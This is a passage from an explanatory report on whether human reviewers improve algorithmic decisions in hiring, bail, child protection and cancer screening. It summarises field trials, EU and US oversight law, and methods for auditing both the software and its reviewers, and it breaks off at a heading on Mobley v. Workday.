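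Results from elsewhere don't fill the gap. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a test of Google's software on 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. The software alone had a sensitivity of 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist to read each image, but its specificity was slightly lower, at 94.3% against 95.2%. The 54.1% isn't comparable with Sweden's 80.5%, because the British study used different software and followed women for 39 months, so it also counted cancers that appeared long after the screening. The first radiologist alone is also an easier standard to beat than two radiologists reading the same image.

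The Swedish researchers could get closer to an answer by using the stored scores to work out which women the software alone would have called back. But if the radiologists had cleared one of these women, the researchers would learn that the software was right about her only when a cancer appeared later.

### What people can still add as models improve

The averaging formula roughly shows what happens when the software improves and the reviewer doesn't. If the software's error falls from 1 point to 0.5 while the reviewer's stays at 1.5, she adds information only if the correlation between their errors is below 0.33. At a correlation of 0.2, the best weighting gives her less than 5% of the weight and reduces the error variance by under 2%, compared with 18% when the software's error was 1 point.

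Her own accuracy may also decline. Sánchez reports a study of four Polish centres where doctors used AI to help find growths called adenomas during colonoscopies. In the three months after the centres introduced the AI, the doctors found adenomas in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it, down from 28.4% in the three months before. This was a before-and-after comparison, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the drop.

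Software doesn't improve evenly, though. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of a mammography program on Norwegian data. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers detected at screening, up from 87.1% for the older one, but both versions gave it to about 45% of the cancers that appeared between screenings. The paper suggests that the accuracy of such software working alone may have plateaued.

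The most obvious thing a reviewer can still contribute is private information. She may have phoned a former manager and learned something that isn't in the file. Because she is using different information, her errors are less likely to coincide with the software's. But the experts that Kuncel and colleagues studied often had extra information and still predicted worse than the formula. The employer would probably do better to have her rate what she learned and let a formula add that rating to the software's score. Her advantage will shrink if employers start giving the software transcripts of such calls.

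People might also catch rare but very harmful errors. Vaccaro and colleagues point out in the 2024 meta-analysis that this could justify keeping people in radiology or bail decisions even where AI is more accurate on average. When some errors are worse than others, an override can be worthwhile even if it is right less than half the time. If missing a cancer is ten times as bad as calling back a healthy woman, a radiologist should call back a woman the software cleared whenever her chance of cancer is above 1 in 11.

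Unfortunately, reviewers may perform worst in these cases. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten British screening staff read 60 mammograms with and without AI. On cancers that the software had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the software and 39% with it. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many cases that the software got wrong. Still, reviewers can't reliably catch the software's misses if they become less careful when it flags nothing.

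Better prediction can't settle questions of value. People can settle most of these questions in advance, when they pick the target variable and the inputs, but some conflicts only become visible in a particular file. For example, a model might give a strong candidate a low score because of years spent caring for a parent. A reviewer who overrides that score for this reason may be making the right decision, but the experiments described here would count the override as an error if the model's prediction came true.

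## Results from hiring, bail and child protection

To judge an override, an employer has to know how the rejected person would have done, and it rarely finds out. Suppose software recommends 300 of 1,000 applicants, and a reviewer hires 260 of them and replaces the other 40 with her own choices. After a year, 80% of the 260 are doing well, compared with 70% of her 40 choices. The fair comparison for her choices is with the 40 recommended applicants she turned down, not the 260 she hired. Her overrides improved the workforce if fewer than 70% of those 40 would have done well, and made it worse if more than 70% would have.

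Guessing from similar people who were hired is risky, because the reviewer may have rejected those 40 for something that isn't in the records, such as a rude answer at interview. This is called the selective labels problem. In *Man and Machine*, a review of risk scores in court, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) explain that it also affects bail, since a court can't observe whether a jailed defendant would have committed a crime if released. The best field studies get around the problem by relying on something decided by chance, such as which judge hears a case, or by using an outcome that is recorded for everyone.

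### When software chose who got an interview

*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) describes an experiment at a large company that was hiring software engineers. The company trained an algorithm to predict who would pass its interviews, then let it overrule experienced human screeners on randomly chosen applications. As a result, some people whom the screeners would have rejected got an interview. The interviewers did not know whether the algorithm or a screener had picked each candidate.

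Candidates selected only by the algorithm were 14% more likely to pass the interview and receive an offer than candidates selected by both the algorithm and the screeners. They were also 18% more likely to accept, and those who joined were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive. More of them were women, members of racial minorities, or people without a referral or a degree from an elite college.

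Cowgill also tested whether combining the two assessments would better predict interview results. The combined predictions gave nearly all the weight to the algorithm, and the screeners' judgment was not more useful than the algorithm's for any group of candidates. Screeners who were told the algorithm's choice deferred to it.

The algorithm learned from the company's own past decisions but did better than copy the screeners' prejudices, partly because the screeners were inconsistent. They usually rejected unusual candidates but sometimes let one through, and those exceptions provided data on how such people performed. If the screeners had rejected every candidate from a less prestigious college, the algorithm would have had no successful ones to learn from.

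This experiment predates today's language models and covers one stage of hiring at one employer. People still conducted the interviews and decided whom to hire.

### Recruiters and software scoring the same interviews

A newer study, *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026), compares recruiters and software working separately. The researchers advertised technology jobs in the United States in 2024 and received 3,296 applications. Professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool used by most Fortune 100 companies then each scored the same 1,019 interviews.

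Shortlists based on the AI's scores had over 10 percentage points more women than shortlists based on the recruiters' scores, and over 7 points more candidates from racial groups other than white and Asian. The AI's scores were generally at least twice as good at predicting applicants' careers 12 months later, including whether they had a job and how senior it was. Recruiters' scores varied with the time of day, and they tended to score later answers much like the first one.

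The researchers looked up careers on LinkedIn, so they could follow applicants whether or not anyone had shortlisted them. This avoids the selective labels problem but measures success in the job market, not performance in a particular job. Since many large employers use the same tool, some applicants may also have found work because the tool scored them highly elsewhere. The study also doesn't show what recruiters would have done if they had seen the AI's scores.

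The interview format also affected which applicants continued. Requiring them to record answers on a platform with no interviewer present cut the share who continued by 45 percentage points compared with having no interview, while a live online interview cut it by 17. Women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete the recorded interviews. An employer that buys such a system for its more balanced scores could therefore lose some female applicants before any interviews are scored.

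### When AI interviewed and people decided

Kuncel and colleagues' research suggested that people should gather information and let a formula combine it. A recruitment firm in the Philippines tested the reverse, with AI gathering the information and people combining it. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment with 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs. The experiment randomly assigned each applicant to a human recruiter, an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then reviewed every interview, along with a standardised test, and decided whom to hire. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* reports that the main results compare the 53,660 applications assigned directly to a human or AI interviewer.

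Of the applicants interviewed by the AI, 9.73% received an offer, compared with 8.70% of those interviewed by a person, a relative increase of 12%. They were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay at least a month. These last two figures are based on everyone assigned to each kind of interviewer, including people who never got an offer, so they don't depend on guesses about how rejected applicants would have done.

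The number of people who started work and the number who stayed a month both rose by a larger percentage than the number of offers. The increase in starts therefore doesn't seem to come only from making more offers, and the additional offers don't seem to have gone to worse candidates. A month is a short time to judge a new employee, but Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report in a later version that hired workers were no less productive.

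One possible reason for the improvement is that the AI covered the required topics slightly more consistently. About 42% of its interviews met the researchers' standard for being comprehensive, compared with 39% of those led by people. Recruiters reviewed the AI's interviews and the ones they had conducted themselves, but not each other's, so they may also have been more generous when they hadn't asked the questions. They gave the AI's interviews higher scores, but relied less on those scores and more on the language test when deciding.

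After an AI interview, 3.3% of applicants reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0% after a human interview, and 78% of those who had a choice picked the AI. However, 5% of applicants interviewed by the AI ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to it. Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory position with the firm after the study.

The experiment supports using software to collect information for people. It can't show whether people should make the final decision, because software didn't make that decision for any group of applicants.

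### Managers who overrule a test, and recruiters who stop looking

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) found that hiring managers who overruled recommendations more often ended up with worse hires, according to the summary in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023). The study compared whole groups of hires, so it didn't need to know how rejected applicants would have performed, but the comparison is only fair if the managers chose from similar applicants. The result is an average, so a manager with good judgment could still be right to overrule a recommendation.

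Reviewers may also pay less attention as the software gets better. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested this with 181 recruiters in a 2022 paper, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. Recruiters with a more accurate AI spent less time and effort on résumés, and judged them less accurately, than recruiters with a less accurate one.

This loss of effort can be reasonable for the reviewer. If it takes three minutes to check a file properly, checking 100 takes five hours. She can find a mistake every 15 minutes on average if the software is wrong in 20 of them, but only one an hour if it is wrong in five. If her employer pays her the same whether or not she finds mistakes, and rarely learns who caught what, she has little reason to keep looking. As the software improves, the employer may therefore lose her second opinion.

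### Judges who overrule a risk score

The most detailed evidence on overrides comes from bail. Courts have kept using fairly simple tools, so older studies are less dated for bail than for hiring. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that most risk scores in use still rely on traditional statistics.

Angelova and colleagues studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who saw risk scores and a recommendation for each defendant between 2016 and early 2020. By law, these judges had to consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest, so it is fair to assess them on how well they predicted it.

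The researchers used differences in leniency between judges to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released. Cases reached judges more or less at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. Here are invented figures for defendants who score below some cutoff.

| Judge | Share released | Misconduct among those released |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60% | 10% |
| Moderate | 75% | 11.5% |
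| Lenient | 90% | 13% |
| Nobody (extrapolated) | 100% | 14% |

Misconduct rises by 1.5 points for every additional 15% released, so if a court released all these defendants, the misconduct rate should be about 14%. An algorithm with that cutoff would release exactly this group. The researchers can then compare it with a judge who chooses the same number of people to release from the whole pool. If 16% of the people she releases commit misconduct, she is doing worse than the algorithm. Comparing them at the same release rate keeps a lenient judge from looking unskilled just because she releases more people.

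The result depends heavily on this method. If the researchers had assumed only the best or the worst about every detained defendant, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of judges would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random.

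The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They resembled their colleagues in age, politics and years of experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The difference seems to be how they used information the algorithm lacked. The less skilled judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little, and too little to aggravating factors noted by court staff. The less skilled judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

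In a survey, the less skilled judges attached more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the skilled ones stressed mental health, substance abuse and money. The study covered only 62 judges, about six of them in the skilled group, which is too few to guide how employers pick reviewers.

These judges all had the scores, so the study compares people using an algorithm with the algorithm alone. It can't show whether the scores improved the judges' decisions.

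### Trials that randomly show judges the score

That comparison requires a court to withhold the score in some cases. Researchers arranged this in Dane County, Wisconsin, from 2017 to 2019 with the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used score based on a person's age and criminal history. In a random half of hearings, the court official could see the score and a recommendation either to require cash bail or to release the person on a signature.

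Such a trial can show which group of decisions contains more mistakes, even though no one knows what the people given cash bail would have done if released. Suppose each group has 1,000 cases.

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released on a signature | 680 | 700 |
| Of those, arrested again | 110 | 100 |
| Of those, not arrested again | 570 | 600 |

Because the groups were formed at random, each should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released. With the score, the court released 30 more of these people, so it must have imposed unnecessary bail on 30 fewer. It also released 10 fewer people who were arrested again, for a total of 40 fewer mistakes.

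*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 first arrests from the real trial and found that seeing the risk score did not significantly reduce the court's mistakes. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports similar final results. The score did change decisions. Among people with a risk score of 5 out of 6 for new crime, for example, 45% got a signature bond when the court saw the score, compared with 58% when it didn't. But 28% of people in the group with the score were arrested again, compared with 27% in the group without.

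Griffin and colleagues suggest two reasons. The score did not separate high-risk from low-risk people very well. Bail also seemed to change the behaviour of only about 5% of those arrested, so even a perfect prediction would not help much.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimate that following the score automatically would have been worse than leaving the decision to the court, mainly because it would have imposed more unnecessary bail. A language model available at the time also did worse than the court. The result for the score is compatible with the finding that an algorithm beat 90% of judges, because a score can rank people well but have a bad cutoff. In the mid-Atlantic study, the researchers moved the algorithm's cutoff to match each judge's release rate. In Wisconsin, Ben-Michael and colleagues used the recommendations as they stood, and these were harsher than the court's decisions.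 The court required cash bail in 25% of cases when it didn't see the score, while following the score would have meant requiring it in 37%. Only about a quarter of people were arrested again, so most of the additional bail would probably have fallen on people who didn't need it.

The Wisconsin evidence also comes from very few decision-makers. Grimon and Mills (2025) say in *Better Together?* that an earlier analysis of the trial evaluated a single judge. If so, its findings may reflect that judge's skill.

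#### Utah

In a second trial, in four Utah counties, judges were harsher than the same score. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 first arrests from this trial. Judges worked from written files, without hearing from the defendant or any lawyers. The score recommended release without cash bail in about two-thirds of cases. Judges who didn't see the score granted this in only 18% of cases, and judges who did see it granted it in 24%.

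Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad one thinks unnecessary bail is. The more weight one gives it, the better the decisions made with the score look, but under some weightings the trial can't show whether decisions are better with the score or without it.

Imai and colleagues argue that a risk score predicts what a defendant will do if released, but not whether bail would change that, which a judge also needs to know. Suppose two defendants each have a 40% chance of being arrested again if released, and bail would reduce the first one's chance to 10% but leave the second's unchanged. They have the same score, but only the first gives the judge a reason to require bail. Treating them differently may look inconsistent, but it is the better decision.

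#### Cover for judges, and fading effects

A recommendation can also influence judges by protecting them from blame. Alex Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied a natural experiment in which judges received an algorithm's recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation made lenient bail decisions 30% to 40% more common in borderline cases. Albright suggests that judges worried less about being blamed for a mistake when the algorithm had recommended release. Judges differed in how closely they followed the recommendations, and lenient recommendations widened the gap in bail decisions between black and white defendants with identical scores.

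Most of the evidence from courts suggests that judges do not rely more heavily on risk scores as they get used to them, unlike Dell'Acqua's recruiters, who relaxed when their AI was good. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) finds that a new risk score in a large Texas county reduced pretrial detention by 8.5%, but that the effect did not last beyond two months. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi likewise find little sign of excessive reliance in courts and conclude that the scores have had modest effects at most.

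### Child protection workers who resisted wrong scores

The strongest evidence for human review comes from child protection. Some agencies in the United States give the workers who screen reports of abuse or neglect a score for each family's risk. At one agency, a glitch caused the software to miscalculate some of these scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova used the glitch to test whether workers noticed the errors. Workers noticed at least some of the time, and were less likely to follow the tool when it had misestimated the risk. Disparities between groups were also smaller than they would have been under the algorithm alone.

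Employers and courts hope for this behaviour when they put a person in the loop. The workers were probably able to resist wrong scores because they had other information, including the allegation itself. The study shows that they resisted wrong scores more than correct ones, but it doesn't show that they caught most of the mistakes. A glitch also produces some scores that look odd beside the rest of the file, whereas someone trying to mislead the workers could choose plausible scores.

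Grimon and Mills provide the best evidence that such tools can help the people they are meant to protect. In a trial with 4,681 families, teams of about five social workers met each morning to decide which reported families to investigate. For randomly selected families, they could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the agency would place a child in foster care within two years. The teams kept full control of the decision.

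The researchers measured results with statewide hospital records, which cover children whether or not anyone investigated their families. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams had access to the score, and most of the benefit came from complicated cases. The teams' notes suggest that the tool saved them from searching through a family's history and let them concentrate on what had changed. They didn't achieve the reduction by investigating more families overall, or by simply picking those with the highest scores.

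Teams with the score also investigated fewer black children whose scores were low, with no detectable increase in harm. But black children made up only about 4% of the sample, so that finding is uncertain. Gaps in harm by race, sex and income roughly halved, but the changes were not statistically significant.

Grimon and Mills estimate that teams with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone. If so, this is a rare example of synergy in real selection decisions. The trial can't prove this, because legal and practical constraints ruled out letting the algorithm decide, so the researchers had to estimate how it would have performed. Random assignment did let them measure directly how much better teams did with the tool than without it.

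Two studies from 2026 give mixed evidence on whether other agencies can expect the same. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a risk score arranged more services and foster care for the children at highest predicted risk, and later received fewer reports of maltreatment. The study found no evidence that racial disparities widened. Reports may have fallen partly because children in foster care no longer lived with their families.

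The other study, *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026), found a much smaller effect. It covered a county whose computer system could display the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Across about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023, the score led teams to investigate somewhat fewer low-risk reports. It had no clear effect on higher-risk reports, and its influence faded over time. Vaithianathan led the development of the tool used in Grimon and Mills's trial, so she had no obvious reason to play down the effect.

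Workers may have had a good reason to set the score aside. It used the family's past records but not the details of the new report, and the law required workers to decide whether that report justified an investigation.

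## What the law asks of human reviewers and how to test them

The child protection workers had information the software lacked and full authority to ignore its score. Lawmakers increasingly try to give other reviewers similar information and authority, but few laws require anyone to check whether those reviewers improve the decisions.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official summary of the law, lists CV-sorting software for recruitment as a high-risk use. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text on human oversight. A company that supplies a high-risk system must make it possible for the reviewer to:

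- understand what the system can and can't do, well enough to notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or not use the system at all
- stop the system safely

The Act requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively, but Article 14 sets no minimum standard, such as a share of errors that reviewers must catch. Article 26 separately requires the employer to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law puts too much of the burden on suppliers, although automation bias also depends on the setting in which people use the software. A supplier can display a warning on the screen, for example, but the employer decides how much time reviewers have for each file.

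These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for hiring and the other uses on the same list, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A product already on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, even if an employer buys it later. Suppliers therefore have a reason to launch before the deadline and put off redesigns. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

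Under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk (Data Protection Report, 2026, a legal blog). An employer therefore can't avoid the high-risk category by adding a reviewer. Hayes Solicitors' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on High-Risk AI* gives the example of software that ranks applicants, which is still high-risk even if an HR manager then signs off on the final hire.

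### How "solely automated" rewards a quick click

By contrast, Article 22 of the EU's older General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Organisations can still make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

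Suppose software recommends rejecting 700 applicants. If the rejections go out automatically, the employer has to satisfy Article 22. If an employee first clicks "confirm" on each one, the employer can argue that a person made the decision and that Article 22 doesn't apply. Confirming all 700 takes about two hours at ten seconds each. Reading each file for three minutes would take 35 hours and bring no additional legal benefit if clicking already counts as human involvement.

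European data protection authorities said in their 2018 guidelines that an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning to Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, and found that human involvement in some of those decisions was little more than symbolic.

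The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed a related gap in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay. After a lender turned a woman down, she asked SCHUFA about her score, and the agency replied that lenders made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Without this rule, the lender could point to the score, the agency could point to the lender, and the applicant could be left without an explanation.

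The same reasoning could cover a company that sells scores to employers. But the Court did not say how much reliance counts as strong, and an employer can still argue that its reviewers weigh many other things. EDPS suggests a stricter rule of thumb, that where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should oversee the system as if it were deciding by itself. That would remove the advantage of having a person quickly click to approve each recommendation, but EDPS offers the rule as practical advice, not as an interpretation of the law.

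### American rules on automated hiring

No US federal law requires employers in general to have a person review automated hiring decisions. Ordinary discrimination law applies whether a manager or a program rejects an applicant, and a few states and cities have added their own rules.

| Rule | What it covers | What it says about human review | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | Tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion | No reviewer required, but the tool needs a yearly bias audit | Enforced since July 2023 |
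| California civil rights regulations | Automated systems used in employment decisions | No reviewer required, but employers must keep records for four years | In force since October 2025 |
| Illinois House Bill 3773 | AI used in hiring and other employment decisions | No reviewer required, but the employer must tell people about the AI, which must not discriminate | In force since January 2026 |
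| Connecticut Senate Bill 5 | Discrimination claims involving AI | Use of AI is no defence | In force since October 2026 |
| California privacy regulations | Technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions | Genuine human involvement takes a decision outside these rules | Due to apply from January 2027 |

The Connecticut provision stops an employer from blaming the software. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) calls it the strictest of its kind in any state. It applies whether or not a reviewer was present, so a nominal reviewer does not help the employer.

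Whether New York City's audit rule applies depends on the reviewer's role. The regulations cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. An employer who says that a recruiter treats the score as one factor among several may not need an audit.

California's privacy rules have a similar trigger but specify that the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. These requirements make it harder to defend approving an output with a quick click. But they still test what the reviewer knows and does, so a reviewer could meet them while making the decisions worse.

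### Does a duty to review legitimise bad software?

Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some restricted solely automated decisions, some required that officials keep their discretion, and some required "meaningful" human input. Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies require, which experiments on biased advice also suggest. He also argues that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial software by offering a safeguard that doesn't work, and that they shift the blame for mistakes to front-line staff.

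Australia's Robodebt scheme fits the second criticism. From 2016 to 2019, software compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax records and raised debts where the two didn't match. EDPS recounts that staff were formally responsible for checking the debt notices, but performance targets rewarded them for issuing more, and many sent notices out without a proper check. In Poland, a job centre adviser reviewed each case and could override the software that sorted unemployed people into three levels of support, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

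*Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025), an article on the AI Act, sets out the opposing case. People may correct some of a system's errors and biases. Software can't be held liable, so someone has to answer for the result and compensate those it harms. A person can also consider circumstances that a standard procedure misses. In the article's example, a teacher finds out that a student with poor marks has a learning disability, an undiagnosed mental health problem or difficulties at home, such as having to care for siblings.

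The argument about unusual circumstances is strong, but it supports appeals more than routine approval. A rejected applicant who appeals can supply facts that aren't in the file and has a strong incentive to point out mistakes. The reviewer then has a few contested cases to study instead of 1,000 ordinary ones. But appeals only help people who suspect a mistake, and most rejected applicants aren't told why they were rejected.

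The accountability argument depends on who is held accountable. A manager who bought the software and set the reviewers' targets had some control over the outcome, but a clerk given ten seconds per file had very little. The EDPS warns against using reviewers as scapegoats, and compares this to blaming a plane crash on "pilot error" when poor training or a badly designed cockpit contributed.

Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, to show evidence that the planned oversight works, and to let the public review both before it goes ahead. A trial like the one in child protection could provide the evidence about oversight. Green doesn't propose leaving everything to software, so the two sides disagree more about who must prove that human involvement helps than about whether people should be involved.

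EDPS distinguishes meaningful oversight from effective oversight. Oversight is meaningful if the reviewer is actively involved and in a position to judge the system's decisions, so that the review is more than a formality. It is effective if their involvement tangibly improves outcomes, for example by preventing harm or making decisions fairer. The definitions overlap, because EDPS also expects meaningful oversight to improve decisions. But an inspector can check whether oversight is meaningful by looking at reviewers' training, workload and authority, whereas checking whether it is effective requires evidence of its results.

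### Auditing both stages

Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply. The software makes a shortlist, and reviewers choose from it.

| | Men | Women | Women-to-men ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlisted by the software | 100 of 200 (50%) | 90 of 200 (45%) | 0.90 |
| Chosen from the shortlist by reviewers | 60 of 100 (60%) | 45 of 90 (50%) | 0.83 |
| Whole process | 60 of 200 (30%) | 45 of 200 (22.5%) | 0.75 |

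Each stage's ratio is above the 0.8 warning mark, but the ratios multiply, so the ratio for the whole process is below it (0.90 × 0.83 ≈ 0.75). The supplier can say that its software passed, and the employer can say that its reviewers did too. If either stage had selected both groups at equal rates, the overall ratio would have been above 0.8.

The 0.83 ratio may also make the reviewers look fairer than they are. If the software applied a higher standard to women, the 90 women on the shortlist should be slightly better candidates on average than the 100 men, and fair reviewers would choose a larger share of them. If it applied a lower standard to women, fair reviewers could produce a ratio of 0.83. The auditor can't tell which happened without an independent measure of the candidates' quality.

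Nor do these figures prove that anyone was biased. Of all 400 applicants, 26.25% were chosen. If men and women had the same chance, the difference between their rates would vary from one round of hiring to the next with a standard error of

√(0.2625 × 0.7375 × (1/200 + 1/200)) = 0.044

The observed difference is 0.075, or about 1.7 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 9% of the time. The usual 5% standard requires a difference of 1.96 standard errors, so this one is not statistically significant.

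That doesn't clear the employer, because the sample is too small to provide much evidence either way. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.54 to 1.05, which includes both severe disadvantage for women and none. If the true rates were 30% and 22.5%, an audit of this size would find a significant difference only about 40% of the time. The same observed rates would be significant with about 265 applicants of each sex, but an auditor would need about 540 of each for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. A small employer may have to combine several years of hiring data.

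Combining data can hide problems too. The software's ratio of 0.90 could come from two kinds of job:

| | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Customer support | 50 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 1.20 |
| Total | 100 of 200 | 90 of 200 | 0.90 |

Research from Stanford University found that a hiring tool can pass an audit in aggregate while systematically screening out applicants from particular groups, according to Sellers (2026) in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*.

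Data protection law has also made it harder for European employers to audit by ethnicity or disability, because it restricts the collection of such information. Since July 2026, Regulation 2026/1744 has allowed employers as well as suppliers to process this information where strictly necessary to find and correct bias. They must restrict access to it and delete it afterwards. The regulation does not require employers to make these checks.

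### Testing the reviewers

Selection rates depend on who happened to apply. Matched applications, which differ only in the protected attribute, avoid this problem and are also more sensitive to bias. For example, an employer could put 200 invented applications through the whole process, each in a male and a female version, with different reviewers seeing the two versions.

| Result for the pair | Number of pairs |
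|---|---|
| Both versions selected | 50 |
| Neither selected | 110 |
| Only the male version selected | 28 |
| Only the female version selected | 12 |

The process selected 78 of the male versions and 62 of the female ones. If these had been 400 unrelated people, z would again be about 1.7. But the 160 pairs with matching results provide no evidence about bias. In the other 40, the process selected only the male version 28 times and only the female version 12 times. A fair process should split these pairs about evenly, and chance would produce a split at least this uneven less than 2% of the time. The auditor can then run the same files through the software alone to see how much of the gap comes from the reviewers.

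To find out whether reviewers notice mistakes, an employer can plant known errors among real cases. EDPS describes software that does this in airport X-ray screening. It inserts pictures of fictional weapons into the images of real bags at unpredictable moments, then immediately tells the screener whether she caught them. In hiring, an employer might attach a recommendation to reject to a file that clearly meets the requirements. The employer has to make up these files or intercept them before they affect a real applicant.

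The test also has to include correct recommendations. Suppose a reviewer catches 24 of 40 planted errors but also overrides 10 of 100 correct recommendations. If the software is wrong in 50 of 1,000 real cases, she will fix about 30 of its mistakes but override about 95 correct recommendations, reducing accuracy from 95% to 88.5%.

The employer can also make half of the planted errors work against men and half against women. If a reviewer catches 15 of the 20 that harm men but only 9 of the 20 that harm women, she may be more willing to accept unfavorable assessments of women. With so few cases, the difference could be chance, so the employer would need to repeat the test or pool the results of several reviewers. The test only covers mistakes that somebody thought to plant, and reviewers who know about it may be more careful than usual. If planted errors are much more common than real ones,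 the results will also overstate how alert reviewers normally are.

Records of overrides are easier to collect because they come from everyday work. For each case, the employer needs to record the recommendation, the final decision, the reason for any change and the time spent, and should keep the applicant's group in a separate file. The overall rate of agreement is hard to interpret by itself. According to EDPS, an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. Planted errors would show whether the officers also follow wrong recommendations.

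Override records also leave out people whom no reviewer saw. In the two-stage audit, the software rejected 100 men and 110 women, and nobody could override those rejections. One possible remedy is for reviewers to check a random sample of such rejections. EDPS points out that checking a sample usually finds mistakes only after they have taken effect, and that it helps people outside the sample only if the employer uses the findings to fix the system.

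Tests that follow up on outcomes take longer. A common one compares how the selected men and women perform later. If the women do better, they may have had to meet a higher standard to get in, but averages can mislead. Suppose everyone needs a score of 60, the two men who get in have 62 and 66, and the two women have 62 and 90. The women average 76 and the men 64, although all four met the same standard. Comparing only people who barely got in is safer, but it leaves fewer people to compare.

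None of these comparisons shows whether the employer would do better without reviewers. To find out, it could let the software's recommendation stand in a random share of cases and compare the results, as the company in Cowgill's experiment did. In bail or child protection, that may be illegal or too dangerous, so an agency may have to settle for testing whether the score helps reviewers, as the trials in those fields did.

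### What New York City's audits have shown

Local Law 144 requires an independent auditor to calculate selection-rate ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, and the employer to publish a summary. The audit covers only the tool, not the people who use it, so the employer in the two-stage example would have to publish the 0.90 ratio but not the 0.75. The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may publish a bad result and continue to use the tool.

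Few employers have published anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires for applicants. The other employers may have broken the law, but they may also not use such tools, or may have decided that their recruiters' discretion puts them outside it, and an outsider can't tell which. The published reports probably look better than a full set would, because an employer with a poor result can drop the tool or conclude that the law never applied.

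Enforcement has been weak. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, as Mills notes. But the city mostly waits for complaints, and it received only two in the first two years, according to a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller. City officials checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. Applicants rarely complain about a tool they don't know about, so the lack of complaints is little evidence that the tools are fair.

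### Mobley v. Workday

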